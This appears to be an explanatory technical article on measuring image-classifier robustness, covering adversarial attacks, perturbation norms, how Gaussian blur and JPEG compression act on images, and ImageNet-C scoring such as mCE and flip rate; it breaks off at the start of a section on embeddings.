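# Blur, compression and perturbation distance as measures of image-classifier robustness

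## Background on image classifiers, altered images and the two meanings of robustness

An image classifier is a program that picks one label for a picture from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. They do well on clear, ordinary pictures, but blur, heavy compression or deliberate tampering can change the label they pick, sometimes when a person would notice nothing wrong. Researchers call resistance to such changes robustness, and they use the word for several different measurements.

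### From pixels to labels

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide as h × w brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and a colour image as three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Inception v3, a network for the thousand-class ImageNet collection, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

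The classifier is a function F that turns the list x into a list of probabilities, one for each class. Most of the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and a difference of 1 always makes the higher-scoring class about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The label is the class with the highest probability, however small its lead.

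Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. The networks that Carlini and Wagner trained reached 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The best published figure for CIFAR-10 was then about 95%.

### Corruptions and adversarial examples

Researchers alter test images in two different ways. One is corruption, a change chosen without looking at the classifier, such as blur, noise, fog or compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test set made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet images at five severity levels each. Four of the 15 are kinds of blur and one is JPEG compression. The same altered images can be used to test every classifier, because they don't depend on the model.

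An adversarial example depends on the model, because it is an image that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a particular classifier mislabel it. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 and impossible to see. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

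Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a range of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as its worst-case accuracy under perturbations within some small size limit. The two can differ greatly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation. A good score under noise or blur is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attacks.

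### The size of a perturbation

Researchers mostly define a "small" perturbation using one of three measures from the family of Lp norms. For a perturbation with values v₁, v₂ and so on, the Lp norm is (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p). Setting p = 2 gives L2, the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest value dominates the sum, and the limit is L-infinity, the largest single change. L0 counts how many values changed, and does not come directly from the formula.

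An attacker might change a grey four-pixel image with brightnesses (0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.40) to (0.20, 0.53, 0.76, 0.40). The perturbation is (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0). Two values changed, so L0 is 2. L2 is the square root of 0.0009 + 0.0016, which is 0.05. L-infinity is the largest absolute change, 0.04. The table compares this perturbation with two others that have the same L2.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
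|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.05, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.025, −0.025, 0.025, 0.025) | 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The three changes are the same size under L2. The single-pixel change is the smallest under L0 and the largest under L-infinity. A claim that one attack makes smaller changes than another is therefore incomplete without the norm used to measure them.

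The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the brightness scale, how changes are counted and the size of the image. Many papers keep brightness on the 0-to-255 scale, where an L-infinity change of 0.04 becomes about 10. In colour images, an L0 count may refer to pixels or to separate colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changed, and note that an earlier attack counted each colour separately, so one pixel could contribute 3. L2 grows with the size of the image. A change of 0.1 to every value has an L2 norm of 2.8 on an MNIST digit, about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 52 on an Inception input, although L-infinity is 0.1 in all three cases. This is one reason to divide a perturbation's norm by the norm of the original image, as average Lp distortion does.

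None of the three norms matches human judgement of how different two pictures look. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this, and use the norms because earlier work did.

### Five attacks

The attacks that matter most here all use gradients. A network's loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and the gradient shows how fast the loss would rise or fall as each pixel value increases. An attacker with a full copy of the network can compute this gradient directly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack software, sorts gradient attacks into two families: fixed-budget attacks, which search for the most damaging perturbation up to a set size, and minimum-distance attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

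Three of the five are fixed-budget attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the same amount, written ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the permitted distance from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that it is about the strongest attack possible with gradient information alone.
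- The least-likely-class attack of Kurakin and colleagues also takes small steps within a fixed L-infinity limit, but it is targeted: it steers towards the label that the network considered least probable for the original image. The mistakes that result are large ones, a dog labelled as an airplane and not as some other breed of dog.

The other two are minimum-distance attacks:

- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is untargeted and works mainly in L2. It treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat near the image, steps to the closest one, and repeats until the label changes.
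- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has versions for all three norms, minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that shrinks as the target class's logit catches up with the highest of the others. A confidence setting, κ (kappa), fixes how large a lead the target class must have before the penalty stops falling.

The size of the perturbation is chosen in advance in one family of attacks and found by search in the other. If an attacker runs FGSM on the four-pixel image with ε = 0.03, every value moves by 0.03, so the L-infinity distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is 0.06 for any classifier, unless a gradient is exactly zero or a value would leave the range from 0 to 1. The distance DeepFool finds carries some information about how close the image lay to a class boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an image as the size of the smallest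 L2 perturbation that changes the image's predicted label. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest one, so the distance it returns is an upper limit on the true figure.

Two Carlini-Wagner distances are comparable only at the same κ, which sets how confident the classifier's mistake must be. At κ = 0, the value in the attack's main experiments, the search can stop as soon as the target class is as probable as the runner-up. At κ = 5, the target class must be about 148 times as probable (e to the fifth power), which generally takes a larger perturbation. The attack is then looking for the smallest change that produces a confident mistake rather than the distance to the boundary.

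An attack can also fail. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM at their smallest setting, a change of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, cut the share of ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 labelled correctly by about half, so many of the altered pictures still got the right label. They call every output of an attack an adversarial image, whether or not it succeeds. Others use the term only for outputs that succeed, so any average or percentage over "adversarial examples" depends on which definition is used.

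### Two tests with one name

Robustness studies use blur in two ways. In one, a tester blurs a set of ordinary test images and measures how many the classifier labels correctly. If it labels 700 out of 1,000 blurred images correctly, its accuracy under blur is 70%. This accuracy is a property of the classifier, and a higher figure is better.

Suppose an attacker has 500 adversarial examples, all of which the classifier mislabels. The attacker blurs them and finds that the classifier still mislabels 400, so the blur survival rate is 80%. This rate describes the adversarial examples, and a higher rate is better for the attacker. Many systems resize, smooth or recompress images before classifying them, and some defenders do this deliberately to try to remove the perturbation. A high survival rate means that blurring at that strength mostly fails to stop that attack.

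Published work has called both quantities "robustness to Gaussian blur", after the most common way of blurring an image by computer. A score of 0.80 under that name could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on which quantity it measures. In an extreme case, a classifier mislabels every blurred image, so its accuracy under blur is 0%. Untargeted adversarial examples against it have a blur survival rate of 100%, because they also get a wrong label after blurring, even though the blur alone would have caused the error. Reading the 100% as the classifier's own score would wrongly suggest that it handles blur well.

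Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, photographed them with a phone and counted how many the classifier still mislabelled. They also tested ordinary image processing, such as changes to brightness and contrast. Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after they are photographed or processed. Unlike a high survival rate, a high destruction rate favours the defender.

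Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that attacks had become so popular a subject that many authors wrote "robustness" when they meant only adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is still a property of a classifier, but when "robustness" refers to a survival rate, it describes the altered image.

### DEEPSEC, the source of the attack measures

The names of several attack measurements come from *DEEPSEC*, which Ling, Ji and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2019. DEEPSEC is a software platform that brought together 16 attacks and 13 defences, with 10 metrics for judging the attacks and 5 for judging the defences. Ling, Ji and colleagues wanted to end the practice of giving each new attack or defence its own private test. One of their opening questions was about the attacks themselves: "Which attacks are more evasive, preprocessing-proof,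 or transferable?"

Four of the ten attack metrics are central here. Average Lp distortion (ALDp) and average structural similarity (ASS) measure how much adversarial examples differ from their originals, ALDp using norms and ASS using a score for visual similarity. "Robustness to Gaussian Blur" (RGB) and "Robustness to Image Compression" (RIC) measure the share of adversarial examples that still work after the images are blurred or compressed. RGB here does not refer to the red, green and blue of colour images.

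The attack experiment used MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their public code, Ling and colleagues train a classifier for each dataset, draw clean images at random, run every attack on them, save the results and then compute the metrics. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, with 85.95% accuracy on clean images. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 test images that the classifier had already labelled correctly.

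The last condition excludes images that the classifier already got wrong without any attack, which were about 14% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If some of these had been among the 1,000, an untargeted attack could have "succeeded" on them with no perturbation, and those zeros would have lowered the average distance. Carlini and Wagner had warned that when a classifier is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. Excluding such images ensures that every error counted was caused by the attack. It also makes clean accuracy on the 1,000 selected images 100% by construction, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the classifier errs on ordinary pictures.

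DEEPSEC's experiments were modest in scale even for 2019. They used two datasets of small images, and the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was about nine percentage points below the best that Carlini and Wagner had cited three years earlier. Carlini (2019) objected to DEEPSEC's conclusions almost at once in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, disputing its analysis and the correctness of its implementations. The definitions of DEEPSEC's metrics can be judged separately from the results it reported with them.

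## What Gaussian blur and JPEG compression do to an image

Testers process ordinary pictures and adversarial examples in the same way, most often with Gaussian blur or JPEG compression. Both have a strength setting, and the same number can produce different amounts of blur or compression in different software. The effect of either on a small perturbation depends on details that published tests often leave out.

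### Averaging neighbouring pixels

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow the bell-shaped Gaussian function:

G(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel, and σ (sigma), the standard deviation, sets how widely the weights spread. The grid of weights is called the kernel, and computing the weighted average at every position is called convolution. Because G is a horizontal bell curve multiplied by a vertical one, software can blur the rows first and then the columns. For a kernel that extends N pixels to each side, Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, says this takes 2(2N + 1) operations per pixel instead of (2N + 1)², or 30 instead of 225 when N = 7.

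Blurs combine by adding the squares of their sigmas. Two blurs at σ = 1 are equivalent to one at about 1.41, not 2.

An image can be described as a sum of waves, and Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of each wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), where σ is the blur's standard deviation in pixels and ω is the wave's frequency in radians per pixel. A wave that repeats every P pixels has ω = 2π/P, so halving P quadruples the exponent. Fine detail fades first because blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, and in a pattern of narrow stripes the light and dark parts cancel. Inside a broad stripe, the neighbours have nearly the same brightness, so averaging changes little.

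The table gives the share of contrast that vertical stripes keep after blurring. The three sigmas are the "mild", "moderate" and "strong" settings for CIFAR-10 in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026).

| Stripes repeat every | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 57% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 4 pixels | 79% | 29% | 0.7% |
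| 8 pixels | 94% | 73% | 29% |
| 16 pixels | 98% | 93% | 73% |

You can check the top-left figure by hand. At σ = 0.5 the bell curve, without its constant factor, is 1 at the centre, e⁻² = 0.135 one pixel away and 0.0003 two pixels away, which is small enough to ignore. Dividing by the total to make the weights add up to 1 gives 0.787 for the centre and 0.1065 for each neighbour. If a row alternates between one unit above grey and one unit below, blurring it leaves a light pixel 0.787 − 2 × 0.1065 = 0.574 units above grey. A checkerboard alternates in both directions, so it keeps 0.574 × 0.574, or about a third, of its amplitude.

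For the same pattern, the frequency formula with ω = π instead gives 0.29 per direction, which would leave the checkerboard only 8% of its amplitude. The results differ because the formula describes a continuous bell curve, while the weights are samples of that curve at whole pixels. *A Survey of Gaussian Convolution Algorithms* (Getreuer, 2013) relates the two by Poisson summation, which gives the response of the sampled weights as a sum of shifted copies of the continuous response. At the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, two copies contribute 0.29 each, and rescaling the weights brings the total to 0.57.

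Lindeberg shows that sampled weights are also noticeably narrower than requested when σ is below about 0.75. At σ = 0.5, their actual standard deviation is about 0.46. Averaging the bell curve over the width of each pixel instead leaves the checkerboard 14% of its amplitude. Lindeberg prefers a kernel derived specifically for discrete grids, which leaves 37%. All of these are legitimate ways to blur with σ = 0.5, but the amplitude they leave ranges from 8% to 37%. By σ = 1 they all remove nearly all of the checkerboard. Getreuer considers the differences between kernels small from there on, so the choice of software matters most for mild blurs.

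### Radius, sigma and kernel size

Blur functions also differ in which parameter the user sets. In the Python image library Pillow, the parameter is named "radius", but Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageFilter* defines it as the standard deviation, with a default of 2. In Getreuer's survey, "radius" instead means the number of pixels a truncated kernel extends on each side of its center.

Pillow approximates Gaussian weights by repeatedly averaging over a short run of pixels, with equal weights except for smaller ones at the two ends. At σ = 0.5, three passes reduce a checkerboard to 33% of its amplitude, which happens to match the result with sampled Gaussian weights.

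OpenCV, another common image library, takes a kernel size as well as a σ. If the user gives a σ of zero or less, OpenCV calculates one from the size. Docs.rs' *Function opencv::imgproc::get_gaussian_kernel* gives the rule as σ = 0.3 × ((size − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8, so size 3 gives 0.8 and size 5 gives 1.1. A kernel of size 5 reaches two pixels each way, so someone could fairly call its radius 2. It would leave four-pixel stripes with roughly a quarter of their contrast, while Pillow's radius of 2 would leave them with under 1%.

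The documentation of the Machine Vision Toolbox, a third library, gives the rule as 0.3h + 0.8, where h is the kernel's half-width, and attributes it to OpenCV. For the same kernel, the result is 0.3 higher than with OpenCV's own formula.

A kernel that is too small also makes the actual σ smaller than the requested one. With σ = 2 and a kernel of size 3, the three weights are almost equal, and the kernel's actual standard deviation is 0.8. Getreuer extends the kernel about 3.5σ each way, or 7 pixels at σ = 2, to keep the truncation error below a thousandth of the image's largest value.

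Sigma (σ) is a distance in pixels, so its effect depends on image size. A σ of 2 is 6% of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, but under 1% of the width of a 224-pixel image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. To match that 6% on the larger image, a tester would need σ = 14. It also matters whether the tester blurs an image before or after resizing it. If software blurs a 1,000-pixel image at σ = 2 and then shrinks it to 224 pixels, the blur in the final image has a σ of about 0.45.

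Blurring also affects small images more at the edges, where the kernel extends past the picture and the software has to fill in the missing pixels. It may treat them as black, repeat the edge pixel or mirror the image. At σ = 2, with a reach of 7 pixels, the filled-in values affect 68% of the pixels in a 32-pixel image and 12% of those in a 224-pixel one. Treating the missing pixels as black darkens the border, which may change a classifier's output separately from the blur.

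### JPEG step by step

The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, published the JPEG standard in 1992 as Recommendation T.81. A typical encoder handles a colour image in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr. Y is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Cb and Cr measure how far blue and red differ from that brightness.
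2. It usually reduces the resolution of the two colour channels, which is known as chroma subsampling. By default, the widely used free library of the Independent JPEG Group (IJG) keeps one Cb and one Cr value for each square of four pixels, according to its source file, Lane (1998), in *jcparam.c*.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that mid-grey becomes 0.
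4. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block, which rewrites the 64 values as amounts of 64 wave patterns.
5. It divides each of the 64 results by a number from a quantisation table and rounds to the nearest whole number.

The encoder then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. The decoder multiplies each number by its table entry, reverses the DCT, adds 128 back and limits the results to between 0 and 255. It then enlarges the colour channels and converts the image to red, green and blue.

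For pixel values s(x, y) in a block, the DCT coefficient for the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is:

S(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and C is 1/√2 when its index is 0 and 1 otherwise. S(0, 0) is eight times the block's average, and S(7, 7) measures the finest pattern, which is close to a checkerboard. The DCT itself loses no information, and a perturbation has the same L2 norm in pixels as in DCT coefficients.

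Step 2 removes some perturbations before any rounding. If neighbouring pixels alternate in colour but not in brightness, averaging over four pixels cancels the pattern. Grey images such as MNIST digits skip steps 1 and 2. MNIST digits are 28 by 28 pixels, and 28 is not a multiple of 8, so the encoder has to pad each digit to 32 by 32. The ITU recommends repeating the last row and column.

JPEG blocks are the same size in every image. In a CIFAR-10 image, each block spans a quarter of the width, so the brightness channel has 16 blocks. Each colour channel has four with the default subsampling. A 224×224 image has 784 brightness blocks.

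### How the quality setting works

Each table entry sets the step size the encoder uses for rounding. The ITU gives one sample table for brightness and one for colour, both based on experiments on what people can see, and describes them as "examples only". In the brightness table, the entry is 16 for the block average and 99 for the finest pattern. In the colour table, 51 of the 64 entries are 99. Because the steps are coarse for fine patterns, JPEG, like blur, mostly removes fine detail.

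The IJG library multiplies these sample tables by a percentage that depends on the quality setting Q. In Lane's code, the percentage is 5000/Q for Q below 50 and 200 − 2Q for Q of 50 or more. The library rounds each scaled entry to a whole number, with a minimum of 1. At quality 90 the percentage is 20, so an entry of 16 becomes 3.2, which rounds to 3, and an entry of 99 becomes 19.8, which rounds to 20.

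| Quality | Percentage | Entry of 16 becomes | Entry of 99 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 80 | 255 |
| 25 | 200 | 32 | 198 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 99 |
| 75 | 50 | 8 | 50 |
| 90 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| 95 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 255 in the top row is the limit for baseline JPEG, the version that every DCT-based JPEG decoder must support. Without the limit, the entry would be 495. Users of the Independent JPEG Group's command-line program can choose whether to apply the limit, so the same program can compress an image in two different ways at quality 10.

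Lane (1999) points out in *JPEG image compression FAQ, part 1/2* that the JPEG quality setting is not a percentage. Raising it from 90 to 95 roughly halves the quantization steps, while raising it from 50 to 55 shrinks them by about a tenth. Quality 100 still loses some information, because the encoder rounds every coefficient to a whole number and may subsample the colours.

The library's default of 75 halves the values in the sample tables. According to the ITU, the result is "usually nearly indistinguishable" from the original, judged by human eyes. Lane warned in the same FAQ that JPEG errors too small for a person to see could still cause trouble for anyone analysing images by machine. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) presents a method that learns the quantization steps for neural networks rather than human viewers.

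### What rounding does to a small change

After decoding, a coefficient can only be a whole multiple of its step. Suppose the step is 20, as it is for the finest brightness pattern at quality 90, and someone adds a small change to the coefficient before compression.

| Original coefficient | After the change | Original decodes to | Changed version decodes to | Change before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
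| 42 | 47 | 40 | 40 | 5 → 0 |
| 48 | 53 | 40 | 60 | 5 → 20 |
| 42 | 62 | 40 | 60 | 20 → 20 |

A change of 5 disappears in the first row but grows to 20 in the second, only because the original coefficients lay in different positions relative to the rounding boundary at 50. In the third row, the change equals the step and is preserved exactly. None of these changes is large in the picture itself. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change of 5 in one coefficient alters the block's pixels by a root-mean-square average of about 0.6, and a change of 20 alters them by 2.5.

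JPEG can filter out perturbations because most fine-pattern coefficients in real photographs are close to 0, in the middle of the interval that rounds to 0. Rounding therefore usually removes small changes to them. If coefficients were equally likely to fall anywhere between two boundaries, JPEG would instead make the perturbation larger in the L2 sense. With boundaries 20 apart, a change of 5 would cross one a quarter of the time, becoming 20 in those cases and 0 in the rest. Its average would still be 5, but its average square would rise from 25 to 100.

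Blur is linear: blurring an altered image gives the same result as blurring the original and the perturbation separately and adding them. At σ = 0.5, a checkerboard perturbation shrinks to a third of its amplitude on any image and at any strength. (Software that stores whole brightness levels adds a small rounding error at the end.)

JPEG at quality 90 affects the same checkerboard very differently. On a flat grey block, a checkerboard of one brightness level above and below grey gives the finest-pattern coefficient a value of 6.6. That is less than half the quantization step of 20, so it rounds to 0. The other coefficients also round to 0, and the pattern vanishes. With an amplitude of two levels, the coefficient is 13.1 and rounds up to 20. The decoded pattern then has an L2 norm of 20, up from 16, and is strongest in the middle of the block. The one-level checkerboard can also survive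 if the block has some texture. If the original finest-pattern coefficient is 8, adding 6.6 gives 14.6. The original decodes to 0 and the altered version to 20, so JPEG triples the change to that coefficient.

Rounding is also a problem for methods that need gradients. Its output stays constant and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to adjust the input. Researchers who want to train or optimise through JPEG replace the rounding with a smooth approximation. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) uses a cubic curve, and *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) uses a sine wave. The DCT needs no substitute because, like blur, it uses only multiplication and addition.

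### Quality numbers in other software

Different JPEG programs have used different quality scales. Lane reported in 1999 that 50 on Apple's scale was about the same as 80 on the IJG scale, and that on Paint Shop Pro's scale higher numbers meant lower quality. Photoshop's top setting of 12 is roughly equivalent to 98 in the image editor GIMP, which uses the IJG scale, according to *Mapping JPEG compression levels between Adobe Photoshop and GIMP 2.4* (2007). Photoshop also turns off chroma subsampling at its higher settings, so raising the quality there can change both the quantization and the subsampling. Quality scales also differ between differentiable approximations of JPEG and the standard codec. Quality 50 in the channel simulated by *Neural Imaging Pipelines* matches about 80 in the standard codec when compared by average pixel error.

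A tester can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the subsampling and the quantisation tables, which the ITU requires in every complete JPEG file. The tables are not enough for Guetzli, a Google encoder that produces ordinary JPEG files. It tries many versions of each image and uses a model of human vision called Butteraugli to measure how different each would look to a person. *Guetzli* (Alakuijala, Obryk and colleagues, 2017) describes how the encoder first chooses among a set of quantisation tables and then replaces the least noticeable coefficients in each block with zeros, which the tables do not record. Its files were 29–45% smaller than those of other encoders at the same Butteraugli score, and most of the saving came from the zeros.

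Debian's manual page *GUETZLI(1)* describes Guetzli's quality setting as a "visual quality to aim for". The encoder can therefore treat two images differently at the same setting, and can set a coefficient to zero that normal rounding would keep. A small perturbation in busy texture, where people are least likely to notice it, is probably more at risk of being removed by Guetzli than by an ordinary encoder with the same quantization tables.

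WebP, Google's web image format, has a lossy mode that predicts each block from neighbouring blocks it has already coded, then transforms and rounds only the prediction error. Its quality scale runs from 0 to 100, like JPEG's, but the numbers control different step sizes. Learned codecs replace the fixed transform with neural networks. One network turns the image into a compact set of numbers, the codec rounds them, and a second network rebuilds the image. Developers usually set compression strength during training by choosing how heavily to penalise file size relative to error, so there may be no quality number to compare with JPEG's.

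## Scoring a classifier on blurred and compressed images

A classifier's accuracy on blurred or compressed images is easy to compute. It is harder to decide how much blur or compression to apply, and to turn the results into a number for comparing models fairly.

### The basic test

The tester measures a trained classifier's error rate (100% minus its accuracy) on the unaltered test set. They then blur or compress every image at several strengths and measure the error rate again at each strength, without changing the classifier. This gives a curve of error rate against strength for each type of processing, and most published scores summarize such curves.

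Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam published an early test of this kind in 2016, in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. They applied blur, noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression and JPEG 2000 compression to ImageNet pictures at a range of strengths, and measured how the accuracy of several networks changed. They chose the strengths themselves, so a group that chose different ones would have had no common scale for comparing results with theirs.

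Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C partly to stop researchers from changing the standard of success or reporting only the corruptions that suited them. It applies 75 combinations of corruption and severity level to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, producing 3.75 million test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of the test corruptions, and researchers should state whether they have done so. Researchers may train on any other data.

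With 50,000 images per setting, the standard error of an accuracy figure is at most about 0.2 percentage points. Using 5,000 images saves time but raises that limit to about 0.7 points, which can be enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy.

### Blur and JPEG settings in ImageNet-C

JPEG compression is one of the 15 main corruptions in ImageNet-C, but Gaussian blur is not. The four main blurs imitate poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a fast zoom. Hendrycks and Dietterich put Gaussian blur in an extra set with speckle noise, spatter and colour saturation, so that researchers could check models during development without tuning them to the main test. A standard ImageNet-C score therefore includes no separate result for Gaussian blur, although the frosted-glass corruption uses it as one step.

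The software package YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, which lists the settings for three image sizes. CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark for CIFAR-10, uses 32-pixel images.

| Severity level | Blur σ, full size | Blur σ, 64 pixels | Blur σ, 32 pixels | JPEG quality, full size | JPEG quality, 64 pixels | JPEG quality, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25 | 65 | 80 |
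| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 18 | 58 | 65 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 15 | 50 | 58 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 7 | 25 | 40 |

The JPEG compression applied to full-size images is heavy even at severity 1, where the quality setting is 25. At that setting, the rounding steps are about four times as coarse as at the common default of 75, and at quality 7 most would be about 14 times as coarse if the format didn't cap them. ImageNet-C therefore tests much heavier compression than most photographs go through. The 32-pixel series starts at quality 80, which is gentler than the default, so JPEG at severity 1 is a quite different test on the two datasets.

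Blur levels for the two image sizes are closer at the highest level than at the lowest. From level 1 to the highest level, σ rises from 0.4% to 2.7% of the width of a 224-pixel image and from 1.3% to 3.1% of the width of a 32-pixel image. Relative to image width, level 1 is therefore almost three times as strong on the smaller image. The first three sigmas for 32-pixel images are also below 0.75 pixels, where Lindeberg found that the blur a program applies depends on how it builds the kernel.

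### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would depend heavily on the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is:

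CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

Here A stands for AlexNet's error rates on the same images. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, scores 104.4.

A model can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, corrupted or not. Relative corruption error is meant to separate the two. It subtracts each model's clean error first, so that only the extra errors count:

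Relative CE(c) = [ΣE(s, c) − 5 × E(clean)] / [ΣA(s, c) − 5 × A(clean)]

Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the relative mCE. The table shows an example with invented error rates. They are the same for every corruption to keep the arithmetic short, so mCE equals CE.

| | AlexNet | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Error at severity 1 | 60% | 30% | 44% |
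| Severity 2 | 68% | 42% | 52% |
| Severity 3 | 76% | 56% | 60% |
| Severity 4 | 84% | 68% | 70% |
| Severity 5 | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| Sum over severities | 380 | 275 | 306 |
| Sum minus 5 × clean error | 160 | 175 | 126 |
| mCE | 100 | 72.4 | 80.5 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 109.4 | 78.8 |

Model A has the lower mCE, and model B has the lower relative mCE. Model B loses less accuracy as the corruption gets stronger, but it makes more mistakes than model A at every level and on clean images. Model A is therefore the better choice for a camera that takes blurry pictures. Relative mCE is useful for checking whether a new design has made a network less sensitive to corruption or only more accurate in general.

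The same thing happens with real networks. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but its relative mCE is 105.0, so by that measure it loses slightly more accuracy under corruption than AlexNet does.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) defines mCE differently, as the average of the model's own error rates over the severity levels, without dividing by AlexNet's. Its relative version subtracts the clean error from that average. In the example, model A's mCE would be 55.0 instead of 72.4, and AlexNet's would be 76 instead of 100. A reader who saw 55.0 in one paper and 72.4 in another could easily think they were scores for two different models.

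Dropping the division by AlexNet's error also changes how much each corruption counts. Suppose a new model's error rate on some corruption is 6 percentage points lower than an older model's. The CE falls by 20 points if AlexNet's average error on that corruption is 30%, but by only 7.5 if it is 80%. Without the division, the score falls by 6 points in both cases. Two models tested on identical images can therefore rank differently under the two definitions.

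### Counting changes of label

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested how steady a classifier's answers are when an image changes slightly. Their second dataset, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 frames, each sequence made from one ImageNet picture. In a motion-blur sequence, for example, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. The ten kinds of sequence include motion blur and zoom blur but not Gaussian blur or JPEG compression.

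The flip probability is the share of neighbouring pairs of frames that the classifier labels differently. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 such pairs, so three changes of label give a flip probability of 10%. In noise sequences, the frames don't follow from one another, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing the classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate. If AlexNet's flip probability is 20%, the flip rate in this example is 50%. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average flip rate over the ten kinds of sequence.

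The flip rate does not use the correct labels, so a classifier that gave every frame of every sequence the same label would score a perfect zero. Because the flip rate measures only consistency, it should be reported with accuracy.

### Measuring movement in an embedding

Many current systems build a classifier or some other tool on top of a vision foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns any image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The foundation model alone may give no labels, so its accuracy under blur can't be measured until someone adds a classifier.

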